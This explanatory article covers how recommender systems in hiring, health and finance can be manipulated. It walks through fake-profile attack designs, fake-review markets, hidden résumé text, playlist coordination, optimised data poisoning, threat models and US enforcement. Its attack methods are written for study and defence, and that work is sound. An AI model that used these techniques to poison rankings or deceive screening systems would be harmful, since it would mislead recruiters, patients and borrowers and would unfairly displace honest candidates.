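# Manipulation of recommender systems and their robustness in hiring, health and finance

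## How recommender systems choose, and what changes when the stakes are high

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as films, products, news stories, job applicants, treatments or loans, for a user or decision-maker. Elaine Rich built the first one, Grundy, in 1979. It used readers' answers to a few questions to sort them into stereotypes and suggest books to match. Later systems rely less on questionnaires and more on users' ratings, clicks and purchases, and on the text that sellers and applicants write about what they offer. Much of this data comes from outside the operator (the organisation that runs the recommender or relies on its output), and anyone who gains from a better rank has a reason to shape it. Manipulation is any deliberate change to a recommender's inputs made to alter its output. Its effect depends on how the software turns those inputs into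 a list.

### From catalogue to short list

Large recommenders work in stages, because an accurate model would take too long to score a whole catalogue for each visitor. Google's online course on recommendation systems lists three stages: candidate generation (or retrieval), scoring, and re-ranking. In its YouTube example, candidate generation cuts billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, and scoring picks about ten to display. Data collection comes before these stages, while logging and retraining come after them and feed the next round.

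Retrieval usually works on vectors, that is, lists of numbers that stand for users and items. As Raja, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models*, set it out, the software keeps every item i whose vector is similar enough to that of the user u:

C(u) = { i : sim(f_u, f_i) ≥ τ }

Here f_u and f_i are the two vectors, sim is a measure of similarity and τ is a threshold. Engineers tune this stage to miss as few good matches as possible and leave the next stage, ranking, to remove poor ones. Retrieval is also cruder than ranking. *OneMall* (2026), an account of the shopping recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, explains that the retrieval model gets facts about the user and the item separately, while the ranking model also gets facts that combine them, such as the user's past clicks on items with the same tag.

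If retrieval misses an item, later stages cannot recover it. In the experiments in *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (2026), for instance, each competing model receives the same K retrieved candidates and can only reorder them. Someone promoting an item must therefore get it through both retrieval and ranking, while someone trying to bury a rival's item only needs to push it below the retrieval cutoff.

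The scoring model assigns each remaining candidate a number, often by predicting several responses, such as whether the user will click and how long they will spend on the item. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for reasons other than relevance before the user sees the first k items. It may drop items the user has rejected, move recent items up, remove some near-duplicates, or reserve places for items that nobody has tried yet.

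The user's response to a recommendation becomes training data. At Kuaishou, each display of an item is combined with the response to form a training sample. Items that are not shown mostly go unrecorded. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, the ranker scores hundreds of items per request. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026) describes storing all the unshown ones as infeasible, and the system it presents keeps the 200 highest-scoring of them per session. While unshown items in a shopping feed are missed sales, in a hiring system they are people whom no recruiter looked at. An operator who may later need to check whom the ranking passed over has to arrange in advance for them to be recorded.

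### Scores from other people's behaviour

Collaborative filtering recommends from patterns in many users' ratings, clicks or purchases and needs no description of the items at all. Its oldest form looks for neighbours. Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues (1994), in *GroupLens*, applied it to Usenet, the discussion boards of the early internet, where readers graded articles from 1 to 5. For each pair of readers the software computes a correlation between −1 and +1 over the articles that both have graded. To predict one reader's grade for a new article, it takes the grades that others gave it, measures each as a deviation from that person's own average, and combines them with the correlations as weights:

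prediction = reader's average + Σ (weight × deviation) ÷ Σ |weight|

Suppose Ana gave three articles grades of 5, 1 and 3. Ben gave them 4, 2 and 3. His grades rise and fall with hers, so his weight is +1. Carl gave them 1, 5 and 3, the reverse of Ana's pattern, so his weight is −1. All three average 3. Ben then gives a fourth article a 5, and Carl gives it a 2. Ben's deviation from his average is +2, and his weight leaves it unchanged. Carl's is −1, and his weight turns it into +1, since Ana has tended to like what he dislikes. The weighted average is (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.5. Adding that to Ana's average of 3 gives a predicted grade of 4.5.

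The weights depend only on the grades, and GroupLens treated pseudonymous and signed ratings alike. If a stranger opens an account, copies Ana's first three grades and gives the fourth article a 1, the new account also gets a weight of +1 and Ana's prediction falls to about 3.3. Resnick and colleagues expected honest ratings because a dishonest reader would spoil the predictions made for his own account. This is a good argument about readers, but it doesn't apply to an account that somebody created only to influence other people's lists.

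Matrix factorisation dispenses with explicit neighbours. In the version that Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe, every user u has a vector p_u and every item i a vector q_i, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers long, and the predicted rating is

r̂_ui = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u

The first three terms are based on averages. In their example, the mean rating over all films (μ) is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than the mean (b_i), and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 less (b_u), so the estimate before matching tastes is 3.9. The last term, the inner product, matches tastes by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. With two invented factors, romance and spectacle, *Titanic* might have the vector (0.5, 1.0) and Joe (−0.4, 0.6). The inner product is then −0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, which raises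 the prediction to 4.3.

Nobody labels the factors in practice, and some have no clear meaning. The software finds them by comparing each known rating with its prediction and adjusting the user's and item's vectors slightly to narrow the gap, while a penalty term keeps the numbers small. Because the item's vector is the same for all users, one account's rating can change that item's score for people who have nothing in common with the account holder. Koren and colleagues were aware of "adversarial users" who try to tilt ratings, and noted that the method can give less weight to observations that deserve less confidence. The operator has to know which observations those are for this to work.

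### Scores from text

Neither form of collaborative filtering can place a new item, because an item without ratings has no neighbours and no meaningful vector. This is called the cold-start problem. Content-based matching avoids it by comparing descriptions. If a vacancy asks for Python, SQL and payroll experience and a résumé mentions the first two, a simple matcher gives it two out of three. The score depends on the description, so it matters who writes it. In the Music Genome Project, the song catalogue behind the internet radio service Pandora, a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of characteristics, whereas on a job site the applicant writes the résumé. If she has done payroll work but described it in other words, she may reword the line to match the advertisement. This is called gaming, and the rules allow it. If she invents the experience, it is an attack, which means manipulation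 through fabricated, concealed or unauthorised inputs.

An LLM-based recommender uses a large language model to make the comparison. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*, describe this as turning recommendation data into textual input and output. One simple prompt in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert on the freelance marketplace Malt, provides a freelancer's profile and a project brief, and asks for the probability of hiring.

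Systems in production have more parts. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, describe one that the job site Indeed runs for recruiters. A language model turns the recruiter's requirements into search queries, which return a pool of thousands of candidates. A model also splits the job specification into required and preferred criteria. A smaller model, which the company fine-tuned for the purpose, then reads the criteria alongside one candidate's profile and assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 5. The score is the expected grade:

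score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

A candidate with probabilities of 0.1 for grade 2, 0.2 for grade 3, 0.5 for grade 4 and 0.2 for grade 5 scores 3.8. Another candidate whose most likely grade is also 4 might score 4.2 and rank higher. If the software kept only the most likely grade, the two would tie. Finally, the best candidates from several searches are re-ranked together.

Wang and colleagues stress that this score is deterministic, whereas off-the-shelf language models gave different scores to identical candidates. Determinism makes scoring more consistent for an unchanged profile, but it does not limit how much the score can change when a candidate rewords the profile.

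Some recommenders also search for text. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) cites RecMind, an agent that makes a plan, queries databases or web search for the facts it needs, and then recommends. With web search, the text these recommenders use includes pages that neither the operator nor the user has chosen.

### Where outsiders can write

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists three kinds of data that an attacker may alter: user profiles with their interactions, user attributes such as age or occupation, and descriptive information about items. Language models and agents have added to this list. Some inputs take effect only after the operator retrains the model, while others affect the next request.

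| Entry point | Who can write there | What it reaches | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Anyone who can register | Neighbour weights, user vectors | When the operator recomputes or retrains |
| Ratings and reviews | Account holders | Training data; review text may also reach a language model | At retraining, or at once for text |
| Clicks, purchases, applications | Visitors, including automated ones | Training data and the user's recent history | At retraining, sometimes within the session |
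| Item text | Sellers, employers, advertisers | Retrieval and scoring | When the index updates |
| Uploaded documents | Applicants, patients, borrowers | The text that the model scores | At the request that includes them |
| Web pages | Anyone who can publish or comment | Search results that an agent fetches | At the next search |
| Assistant memory | The user, and anyone whose text ends up in the stored notes | Later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |

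A conversational assistant may have a memory, meaning notes about its user that it keeps between sessions and adds to later prompts. If it makes a note from a document or web page that a third party wrote, that party's text can affect recommendations long after the user has closed the page.

No system has all of these openings, and closing one may widen another. Indeed's ranker learns mainly from relevance grades that another language model gives to pairs of jobs and jobseekers, although observed outcomes take precedence where they exist. It therefore does not need millions of logged interactions, which limits the effect false clicks could have. But what jobseekers say about themselves can influence the ranker twice, first when the labelling model grades training examples and again when the ranker scores a live candidate.

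### Candidates, treatments and loans

A consequential domain is a use in which a wrong recommendation can seriously harm someone's health, money, work or rights. Recommenders are already used in such domains. In a live experiment, Indeed's new ranker cut the rate of poor matches for employers by 27.3% and raised the employer "keep rate" by 7.07%. Both figures measure the quality of a shortlist, not what happens to candidates after they are hired. For health and finance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) pointed to medical recommendations, bank loan systems, insurance and the stock market. They warned that fake transactions could distort a financial prediction and fake cases could lead to a wrong diagnosis, but they reported no incident of either kind.

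Recommender methods in hiring, health and finance come from entertainment and retail, where data is unusually plentiful. Koren and colleagues considered films well suited to recommendation because many customers watch the same film and each customer watches many. Few people take out many mortgages or have the same operation repeatedly. Job vacancies also close quickly, as *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (2026) points out, so each one collects little data. In the experience of Wang and colleagues, a conventional neural ranker for recruitment needs on the order of millions of interactions, far more than a specialised hiring platform collects. Sparse data causes mistakes even without an attack, and it means a handful of false entries can make up a large share of the system's data.

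In hiring and lending, feedback is slow and often never arrives. A viewer who dislikes a film switches it off within minutes, but an employer takes months to find out whether a hire was a good one and never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. A lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted. Developers then train on whatever they can log. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of recruitment systems, Zhao and Wei (2026) object that clicks and applications mix up whether people saw the vacancy or the candidate at all, whether they were interested, and whether the candidate was qualified. They add that "matching" covers different tasks, from estimating whether a person meets the requirements to predicting whether either side will reply. It hardly matters which of these a high score reflects when recommending films, but a recruiter who mistakes a predicted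 reply for a judgement of competence will reject the wrong people and may have no later evidence that reveals the mistake.

Some requirements are also absolute. A nurse without the necessary licence is ineligible for the post, however well they match it otherwise, and a drug to which the patient is allergic is unacceptable even if it suits most similar patients. Job recommenders must respect such limits on eligibility and skills, but a method optimised for good average predictions will not enforce them by itself.

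A bad film recommendation wastes an evening. By the time anyone notices that a hiring system ranked an applicant too low, the employer has probably filled the post. A borrower may face a penalty for leaving an unsuitable loan early, and some treatments cannot be undone. Correcting the model helps only the people who come later, so in these fields checking a recommendation is more useful before anyone acts on it than after.

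Finally, the person who bears the consequences is often not the user. Recruiters use rankings that affect candidates, clinicians use ones that affect patients, and loan officers use ones that affect applicants. (A patient or saver who asks an assistant directly is both the user and the person affected.) A viewer can see that a suggested film is wrong for her and ignore it, but a candidate ranked ninetieth generally does not know that there was a list, and the recruiter, who sees only the top of it, has no reason to complain. Indeed's earlier scoring method optimised only for the employer's side, and in the company's simulation there was more room for improvement on the jobseeker's side.

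## Deciding who might manipulate the system, and at what cost

A list of entry points shows where outsiders could feed data into a system, but not who has a reason to. A music service and a loan comparison site may both learn from clicks, but a higher rank earns a musician a fraction of a cent per play, while it may earn a lender a borrower for twenty years. A threat model describes who might manipulate the system, what they want, what they know, what they can change and what they can spend. Most systems need several, one for each kind of person who could gain from manipulation.

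### What to write in each field

An actor may aim to promote a target item, demote it, or degrade everyone's recommendations so that users give up on the service. The goal should be specific enough for a tester to measure, such as "reach the top ten for payroll clerks in Leeds" rather than "abuse the ranking".

A manipulator's knowledge of the system can range from the model's full weights to a hunch about which words matter. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) reviews published attacks that need different amounts of knowledge. One requires complete access to the weights, while another reconstructs them by sending the recommender many queries. The paper's own method needs only an estimate of how popular each song is. An operator who assumes that outsiders know nothing because the code is private will therefore miss some of the easier methods.

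The entry point is whatever data the actor can add or change, such as reviews for a seller or an uploaded résumé for an applicant. The budget covers money, time and accounts, with a price for each where one exists. The last field, the need for concealment, depends on what the actor would lose if the operator noticed. An actor who has to stay hidden must make false entries look like honest ones, which takes more work and limits how many they can add at once.

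| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Entry point | Budget | Need for concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Promote own product | Good ratings raise rank | Reviews, product text | Refunds and commissions for reviewers | High, since platforms ban sellers who buy reviews |
| Job applicant | Reach the shortlist | The advertisement, and advice from other applicants | Own résumé | An evening | None for rewording, high for invented or hidden text |
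| Competitor | Demote a rival | The public ranking | Bad reviews, false clicks | Similar to the seller's | High |
| Coordinated group | Promote a shared favourite | Public popularity counts | Members' own accounts | Little per member, plus the work of organising | Low, unless the operator discounts coordinated activity |
| Operator or paying partner | Steer users towards what pays | Complete | Weights, re-ranking rules, display | The partner's fee | High towards users, none towards the system |

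Sellers seem to attack rivals' products less often than they promote their own, at least in the markets researchers have studied. In the Facebook groups covered by *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), Amazon sellers bought only positive reviews. But *Towards Understanding and Detecting Fake Reviews in App Stores* (2019) identified 43 providers of fake app reviews, whose customers can choose positive or negative ones. One likely reason for the difference is that a seller who promotes his own product keeps the whole gain, whereas a seller who damages one of twenty rivals shares the gain with the other nineteen. This deterrent disappears when two firms dominate a market or two candidates remain for a post.

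The table includes the operator because safeguards against outsiders don't stop an operator from manipulating its own system. The health-records company Practice Fusion took money from an opioid maker to shape clinical alerts, and the comparison site LendEDU, according to US regulators, sold places in its rankings. An operator can also bias the data without changing the model. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that the fashion retailer SHEIN would pay $100 million to settle US government claims, including a claim that it had suppressed negative reviews. A hospital or employer that buys a recommender should also fill in this row for its vendor and ask who else pays the vendor.

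### Where gaming ends and an attack begins

An applicant games the ranker by rewording true experience and attacks it by inventing experience. The operator's rules partly determine the boundary between the two, and some cases fall close to it.

Rewording a résumé may even make the ranking more accurate, for instance if an applicant changes "office administration" to "managed monthly wages for forty staff" and that was her job. If she only helped with the wages, the same edit misrepresents her experience, but a ranker that uses only résumés cannot distinguish the two cases.

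A paid but sincere review is harder to classify. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) distinguishes "incentivised" reviews, where the seller pays for any informative review and the reviewer usually discloses it, from "fake" ones, where payment depends on a positive verdict and nobody mentions it. US law draws a similar line. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm KJK, gives the example of a discount in exchange for a five-star review, which breaks the federal rule even if the reviewer liked the product. A discount for a review of any kind doesn't automatically break it. The reviewer's sincerity doesn't settle the matter because the seller pays only happy customers to speak, so a recommender that averages the ratings gets a misleading result even though each review may be true. Reviews are therefore an attack in the sense used here when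 payment depends on a positive verdict and is hidden from the reader.

An applicant might list six skills she really has in white text on a white page. The skills are real, but the recruiter who opens the file doesn't see what the software scored. This concealment makes the list an attack, although listing the same skills visibly would have been ordinary gaming. Hiding real skills does less harm than inventing a licence, so an operator can reasonably treat the two differently.

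How an operator should respond depends on whether someone is attacking the system or gaming it. The operator can remove an attacker's input or close the attacker's account. People who game the system are following its rules, so it is better to change what the system rewards than to punish them.

### How a published rule changes the data it meets

Gaming is predictable, because people will change their features when the gain exceeds the cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turn this into a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f that accepts people (+1) or rejects them (−1). Contestant sees the rule and may change his features from x to y at a cost c(x, y). He picks the y that maximises

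f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person changes his features only if he can reach acceptance for less than 2. Jury wants the rule to classify as many people as possible correctly according to their *original* features, after everyone has responded to it.

In an invented example, an employer screens applicants with a test, and those whose uncoached score is above 70 can do the job. Coaching costs 0.1 per point and teaches nothing useful, and passing is worth 2 to each applicant. If the employer announces a pass mark of 70, everybody with an uncoached score above 50 can reach it for less than 2, and the employer can't distinguish an applicant coached up from 55 from one who scored 70 without coaching. If she announces 90 instead, coaching is worthwhile only for applicants with an uncoached score above 70, so the people who pass are those who can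 do the job.

With the higher mark, however, an applicant with an honest 75 must spend 1.5 on useless coaching to get what she deserved anyway, and she fails if she cannot afford it or has never heard of it. The employer's accuracy looks excellent under the model's assumption that everyone responds.

Raising the mark works here because the cost has a simple structure. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it has the form

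c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where c₁ depends only on the starting point and c₂ only on the destination. For such costs they give an efficient learning algorithm whose accuracy comes as close as desired to the best that any rule could achieve against strategic people. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the bad news to local optima, meaning rules that no small adjustment would improve. Both are worst-case results. They leave room for a decent rule in a particular system, but a vendor who claims a fast method that makes any screening rule optimal against gaming is claiming too much.

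Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using their own estimate of what it costs spammers to change their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost estimate was partly wrong. Spammers are an easier case than applicants in one respect, because nobody objects if the rule imposes costs on them.

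Keeping a rule secret offers limited protection, because it can leak and outsiders can often infer it from who gets accepted. When building a threat model, it is safer to assume that applicants and sellers will learn roughly what the system rewards.

When a system ranks applicants, they compete for a limited number of shortlist places, which the accept-or-reject game leaves out. If all applicants reword their résumés equally well, the order hardly changes and their effort gains them little. But if one applicant doesn't reword hers while the others do, she drops to the bottom, so even reluctant applicants have a reason to join in.

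### Improving the person or only the score

Hardt and colleagues open with the example of a school that wants to predict which pupils will do well. The number of books in the parents' home correlates strongly with success, so the school could use it for admissions. But books are cheap, and parents who know the rule can raise their child's score by filling an attic with unread ones, which teaches the child nothing.

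Their model treats every change this way, since the right answer depends on a person's original features. In practice some changes are worth encouraging. An operator can go through the features one by one and write down the cheapest way to raise each:

| Feature | A change that improves the person's position | A change that improves only the score |
|---|---|---|
| Skills on a résumé | Learning SQL | Adding "SQL" after an hour's tutorial |
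| Card debt on the day of a loan application | Paying it off from income | Covering it for a week with a relative's money |
| Blood pressure at a single check-up | Regular exercise | Skipping the morning coffee |

If the option in the right-hand column is much easier, most people will choose it. Measuring something else, such as performance on a short SQL exercise or six months of account balances, may fix this. Past data alone cannot reveal the problem, because it was collected before people had a reason to change the feature. A model tested on that data can look accurate, then lose that accuracy once applicants know what it rewards.

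### Fans who reorder playlists

People can also pool their influence. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested in simulation whether fans could boost a little-known artist by adding one song each to playlists they already owned. They used a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed, which recommends songs to follow those on a playlist. They trained it on a million playlists that US Spotify users made between 2010 and 2017. A randomly chosen share of the playlists, α, belonged to the fans, and each fan inserted the same new song once and changed nothing else.

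The researchers measured amplification, which for a new song is

amplification = share of other playlists for which the model recommends the song ÷ α

An amplification of 1 means that the song's share of recommendations matches its share of the training data. When a group controlled 0.02% of the playlists, inserting the song at random positions or always at the same position gave an amplification of zero. Placing it directly after the rarest song on each playlist gave about 23. The training data contains very few examples of what follows a rare song, so one more example has a large effect on the model. For larger groups, placing the song just before popular ones worked better, with an amplification of about 10 when they controlled 2% of the playlists.

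Amplification peaked at 25, which gave the song 40 times as many recommendations as an average song with equally few appearances. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner put the group's size at that peak at 60 playlists in their introduction, but at 0.025% of the data, or about 250 playlists, in their results. If the group had 250 playlists, the model recommended the song for roughly one playlist in 160, which would be a large audience for a newcomer but a modest one for a star.

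The fans needed little knowledge of which songs were rare. The researchers judged rarity from public stream counts from 2024, years after people had made the playlists. A group with 1% of the playlists still got over 85% of the effect it would have had with complete information.

Fans who coordinate their playlists to promote a song are gaming the recommender rather than attacking it, unless the platform's terms forbid coordination, because the accounts are real, the fans own the playlists, and nobody has lied. Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, the promoted song displaced a relevant one in fewer than 15% of the cases where the model recommended it, and the losses were spread over songs of all levels of popularity. But the method works whatever the motive, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that one person with many playlists or an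 already famous artist could also use it. A threat model therefore has to describe what a group can do to the ranking, whatever the operator thinks of the group's cause. Displacement also has different consequences outside music. In hiring, for example, adding one candidate to a full shortlist of ten removes another.

### The market for fake reviews

Sherry He and colleagues observed the trade in fake Amazon reviews directly by sending research assistants into private Facebook groups where sellers recruited reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 review requests a day, although the same people often belonged to several groups. The reviewer buys the product, posts a five-star review, and the seller refunds the price through PayPal. For about 15% of the products, sellers also paid a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because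 the reviewer bought the product, Amazon labels the review a verified purchase.

Recruiters for incentivized reviews reached many people who were not looking for such work. Three quarters of the reviewers interviewed for *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) entered the trade through targeted Facebook advertisements, which means one recommender was being used to find people to manipulate another.

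He and colleagues followed roughly 1,500 products. After a seller started buying reviews, the number of reviews per week about doubled and the product moved up in Amazon's search results. The average rating also rose, but fell back within two to four weeks. Sales increased, then dropped after the seller stopped buying reviews. Because sellers may have advertised more at the same time, the researchers used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews en masse to isolate the effect of the bought reviews. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions didn't get the usual boost. Comparing them with other products whose sellers had bought reviews showed that the manipulation itself raised sales.

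An operator who looks for manipulation only among new or badly rated products would miss much of it. Products whose sellers bought reviews had slightly higher average ratings than comparable ones, and many already had plenty of reviews. Hardly any belonged to well-known brands. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, especially for young products, which suggests that customers had bought something worse than they expected.

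Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, and it seemed to choose the right ones. But the deletions took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already benefited. These findings cover only sellers who recruited in groups that outsiders could join, on one platform, before language models made plausible review text almost free. The market may be a very different size today.

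### The US rule and its enforcement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has had a specific rule against this trade since 21 October 2024. The rule forbids businesses to create, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they express a particular opinion, good or bad. According to Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance*, a business is liable if it knew or should have known that the reviews were false, and penalties can reach $53,088 per violation.

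Enforcement began slowly. By late December 2025 the FTC had alleged a violation in only one case (DLA Piper, 2025) and had just sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. It also cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that it had accused of letting subscribers generate deceptive reviews. Mondaq reports that the Commission now considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation.

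More cases followed in 2026. The FTC's *TruHeight Complaint* alleges that employees of a company selling supplements to make children taller wrote five-star reviews of products they hadn't used, and that customers got discounts for five-star reviews. It also alleges that the company had about 176 automated social-media profiles, 156 of them bought and the rest made by a contractor. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* recounts the government's May lawsuit against Premium Home Service, which allegedly posed as a local repair business while employing no technicians. Legal 500's *FTC's Actions Against Fake Reviews In GovAssist And Digital Forensics* (2026) describes two further lawsuits in October. In these cases the fake reviews supported some other alleged deception, so the cases provide little evidence about the risk to a firm that buys reviews for a decent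 product.

The rule also has gaps that matter to an operator. The FTC didn't invoke it against GovAssist, a passport-services firm. According to Legal 500, its provisions on fake reviews apply only to those who wrote, created, bought or sold the reviews. The rule doesn't cover a company that merely has false reviews on someone else's website. It also doesn't cover false clicks, reordered playlists or invented résumés, which aren't consumer reviews.

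### When manipulation pays

The market prices and the penalties fit into one inequality. An attack with fake accounts is worth attempting if

n · p + q · F < G

where n is the number of accounts, p the price of each, q the probability of a penalty, F its size and G the expected gain.

The following figures are invented. A seller considers buying 50 reviews at $20 each, for a total of $1,000. He estimates a 1% chance of a $20,000 penalty, which adds $200 to the expected cost. He also expects 150 extra sales at a profit of $12 each, or $1,800. After subtracting the $1,200 expected cost of the attack, he expects to gain $600.

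The seller would lose money if the platform deleted the reviews early enough to halve the extra sales, because his gain would fall to $900. He would also lose money if each account cost more than $32, so raising the cost of accounts can serve as a defence. Accounts that stop working early have a similar effect. In the TruHeight case, the contractor reported that 97 of the 176 profiles still worked, and that it had expected roughly this level of losses. At that survival rate, our seller would have to buy 91 accounts to keep 50, at a cost of $1,820 for the accounts alone.

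The penalty is the hardest term to estimate. If all 50 reviews drew the maximum fine, the total would be about $2.65 million, and a one-in-3,000 chance of paying it would be enough to deter him. Actual penalties depend on what a company can pay. The FTC obtained a $4 million judgment against TruHeight and its two principals but suspended most of it once they paid $750,000, because they couldn't pay the full amount. The case also covered false health claims, so neither figure is the penalty for fake reviews alone. Researchers have started to treat the penalty term as something the rule-maker can choose. The full title of *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names audit risk as the lever.

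The same defences may fail when the product is more valuable. Suppose a mortgage broker earns $2,000 (again an invented figure) from each new borrower. One extra customer would cover the whole $1,200, even if the platform deleted the reviews within days. Where data is sparse, the broker may also need far fewer than 50 accounts. An operator therefore cannot assume that a level of protection that works for kitchen goods will also work for loans or clinics.

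The terms also differ for the other actors. Fans want an audience for their favourite artist and mostly use their own time. A paying partner needs no accounts and compares the operator's fee with the extra business. For a job applicant who hides a line of text in her résumé, n is 1, p is a few minutes' work and G is a salary. The only other term in the inequality is the chance that the employer notices, multiplied by what she would lose, which is very little if she expected a rejection anyway.

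## Testing a system that learns from behaviour: fake profiles and poisoned data

The price of an attack with fake accounts depends on how many accounts it takes, which depends on how far each one moves the target item in the ranking. A tester can measure this by adding fake accounts to a copy of the system and its data, retraining the model and checking where the item now appears. Researchers call such an attack data poisoning, which means adding or altering training data so that the model makes the recommendations the attacker wants. They have run these tests for more than twenty years, at first with hand-designed profiles and now mostly with profiles generated by software.

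### The parts of a fake profile

A fake profile is an account whose ratings or clicks somebody invented to influence recommendations made to others. It has up to three parts. The target item gets the highest rating if the attacker wants to promote it and the lowest if he wants to bury it. Filler items, usually picked at random, make the account look used and give the software something to compare with real people's ratings. Some profiles also contain a few chosen items, typically popular ones, that tie the account to an audience. Four families of attack differ in how they fill these parts:

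| Attack | Filler items | Chosen items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rated around the overall average | None | The average rating across the system |
| Average | Each rated around its own average | None | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Rated at random | Very popular items, rated highest | Which items are popular |
| Segment | Rated lowest | Items the intended audience likes, rated highest | What that audience likes |

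A profile from the average attack agrees with most people about most items, so it resembles more real users than a random profile does. The attacker needs more information, but many shops show the average rating next to each product. A bandwagon attack requires only a bestseller list. The fake profile rates the bestsellers, so it resembles the many real customers who own them. In a segment attack, the seller of a back-pain device would give top ratings to the cushions and exercise books that people with back pain buy, so that the device is recommended to those customers and few others.

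*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) credits the random and average attacks to Shyong Lam and John Riedl, who published them in 2004. Michael O'Mahony and co-authors analysed how well collaborative filtering withstands false ratings in the same year. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the bandwagon and segment attacks to Bamshad Mobasher and co-authors, who published an analysis of attack models in 2007. Mobasher's group also designed attacks solely to demote items. One of these, the love/hate attack, gives the target the lowest rating and random filler items the highest. The attacker doesn't need to know anyone's ratings.

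### Why thin data is dangerous

Suppose a recommender predicts a user's rating of an item as the plain average of the ratings from the ten most similar users. All ten gave the item a 2, so the prediction is 2.0. An attacker then adds four profiles that match the user more closely than four of those neighbours do, and each gives the item a 5. Because the software counts only ten neighbours, the fakes push four real people out:

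(6 × 2 + 4 × 5) ÷ 10 = 3.2

If the software finds only three neighbours who have rated the item, replacing one with a fake profile raises the prediction from 2.0 to (2 + 2 + 5) ÷ 3 = 3.0. With ten neighbours, the same fake would raise it only to 2.3. One fake account can therefore shift the prediction for a rarely used treatment or a short-lived vacancy as much as several would for a popular film.

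Researchers report the effect of an attack in two ways. Prediction shift is the change in the predicted rating:

prediction shift = average of (prediction after the attack − prediction before it)

It is 1.2 with ten neighbours and four fakes, and 1.0 with three neighbours and one fake. But users see lists, not predictions. If the tenth place on this user's list requires a prediction of 4.0, neither shift gets the item onto it, while an item that already stands at 3.9 needs a shift of little more than 0.1. The hit ratio at k counts appearances on the list instead:

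HR@k = real users who get the target among their top k items ÷ real users tested

An HR@20 of 1% means that the target is among the first twenty items recommended to one user in a hundred. Some users would have seen it there without the attack, so judging the attack's effect also requires the same system's hit ratio before the attack.

### Fake data as an optimisation problem

Hand-designed profiles do little against the models that researchers now test. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues added 1% fake users to MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings from about 6,000 people, and tried to promote five films at a time. They counted a hit if any of the five reached a user's top twenty. For BPR, a classic collaborative-filtering method, fake profiles with random filler items raised the hit ratio from 2.94% to 2.96%. Drawing a tenth of the items from the most popular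 films raised it to 2.98%. Both increases were much smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the same test.

Stronger attacks let software choose the clicks. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, set this out as a problem with two levels:

choose fake data F to minimise A(θ*)

subject to θ* = the parameters θ that minimise T(real data, θ) + T(F, θ)

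T is the training loss, which measures how badly the model fits the data. A is the attack loss. To promote a target item t, they use

A = − Σ_u log( exp(r_ut) ÷ Σ_i exp(r_ui) )

where r_ui is the model's score for real user u and item i. The fraction grows as the target's score rises above the scores of other items, and A falls. The lower level of the problem is the operator's ordinary retraining, which the attacker cannot touch. He controls only F and has to anticipate what the model will look like after it has learned from the real and fake data together.

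Even in Tang and colleagues' small synthetic test, with 100 fake users and 300 items, there were 2 to the power of 30,000 possible versions of F, too many to try. Their software instead trains a model on the combined data, calculates which changes to the fake clicks would lower the attack loss, makes a small change in that direction, rounds the result to clicks and non-clicks, and trains again. They ran 50 such rounds of 100 training steps each.

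The calculation in the middle of each round has two terms:

effect of F on A = direct effect + effect through the trained parameters θ*

Tang and colleagues found that four earlier studies had left out the second term, as if the model's parameters did not depend on the fake data. For most models that learn vectors for users and items, the direct effect is zero, because fake clicks influence real users' scores only through training. The omission made the attacks look weaker than they could be. On the synthetic data, following the effect through all 100 training steps put the target in the top ten for 57% of real users, against 37% when the software followed only about the last five. (One account in ten was fake in this test, so neither figure is a forecast for a real platform.)

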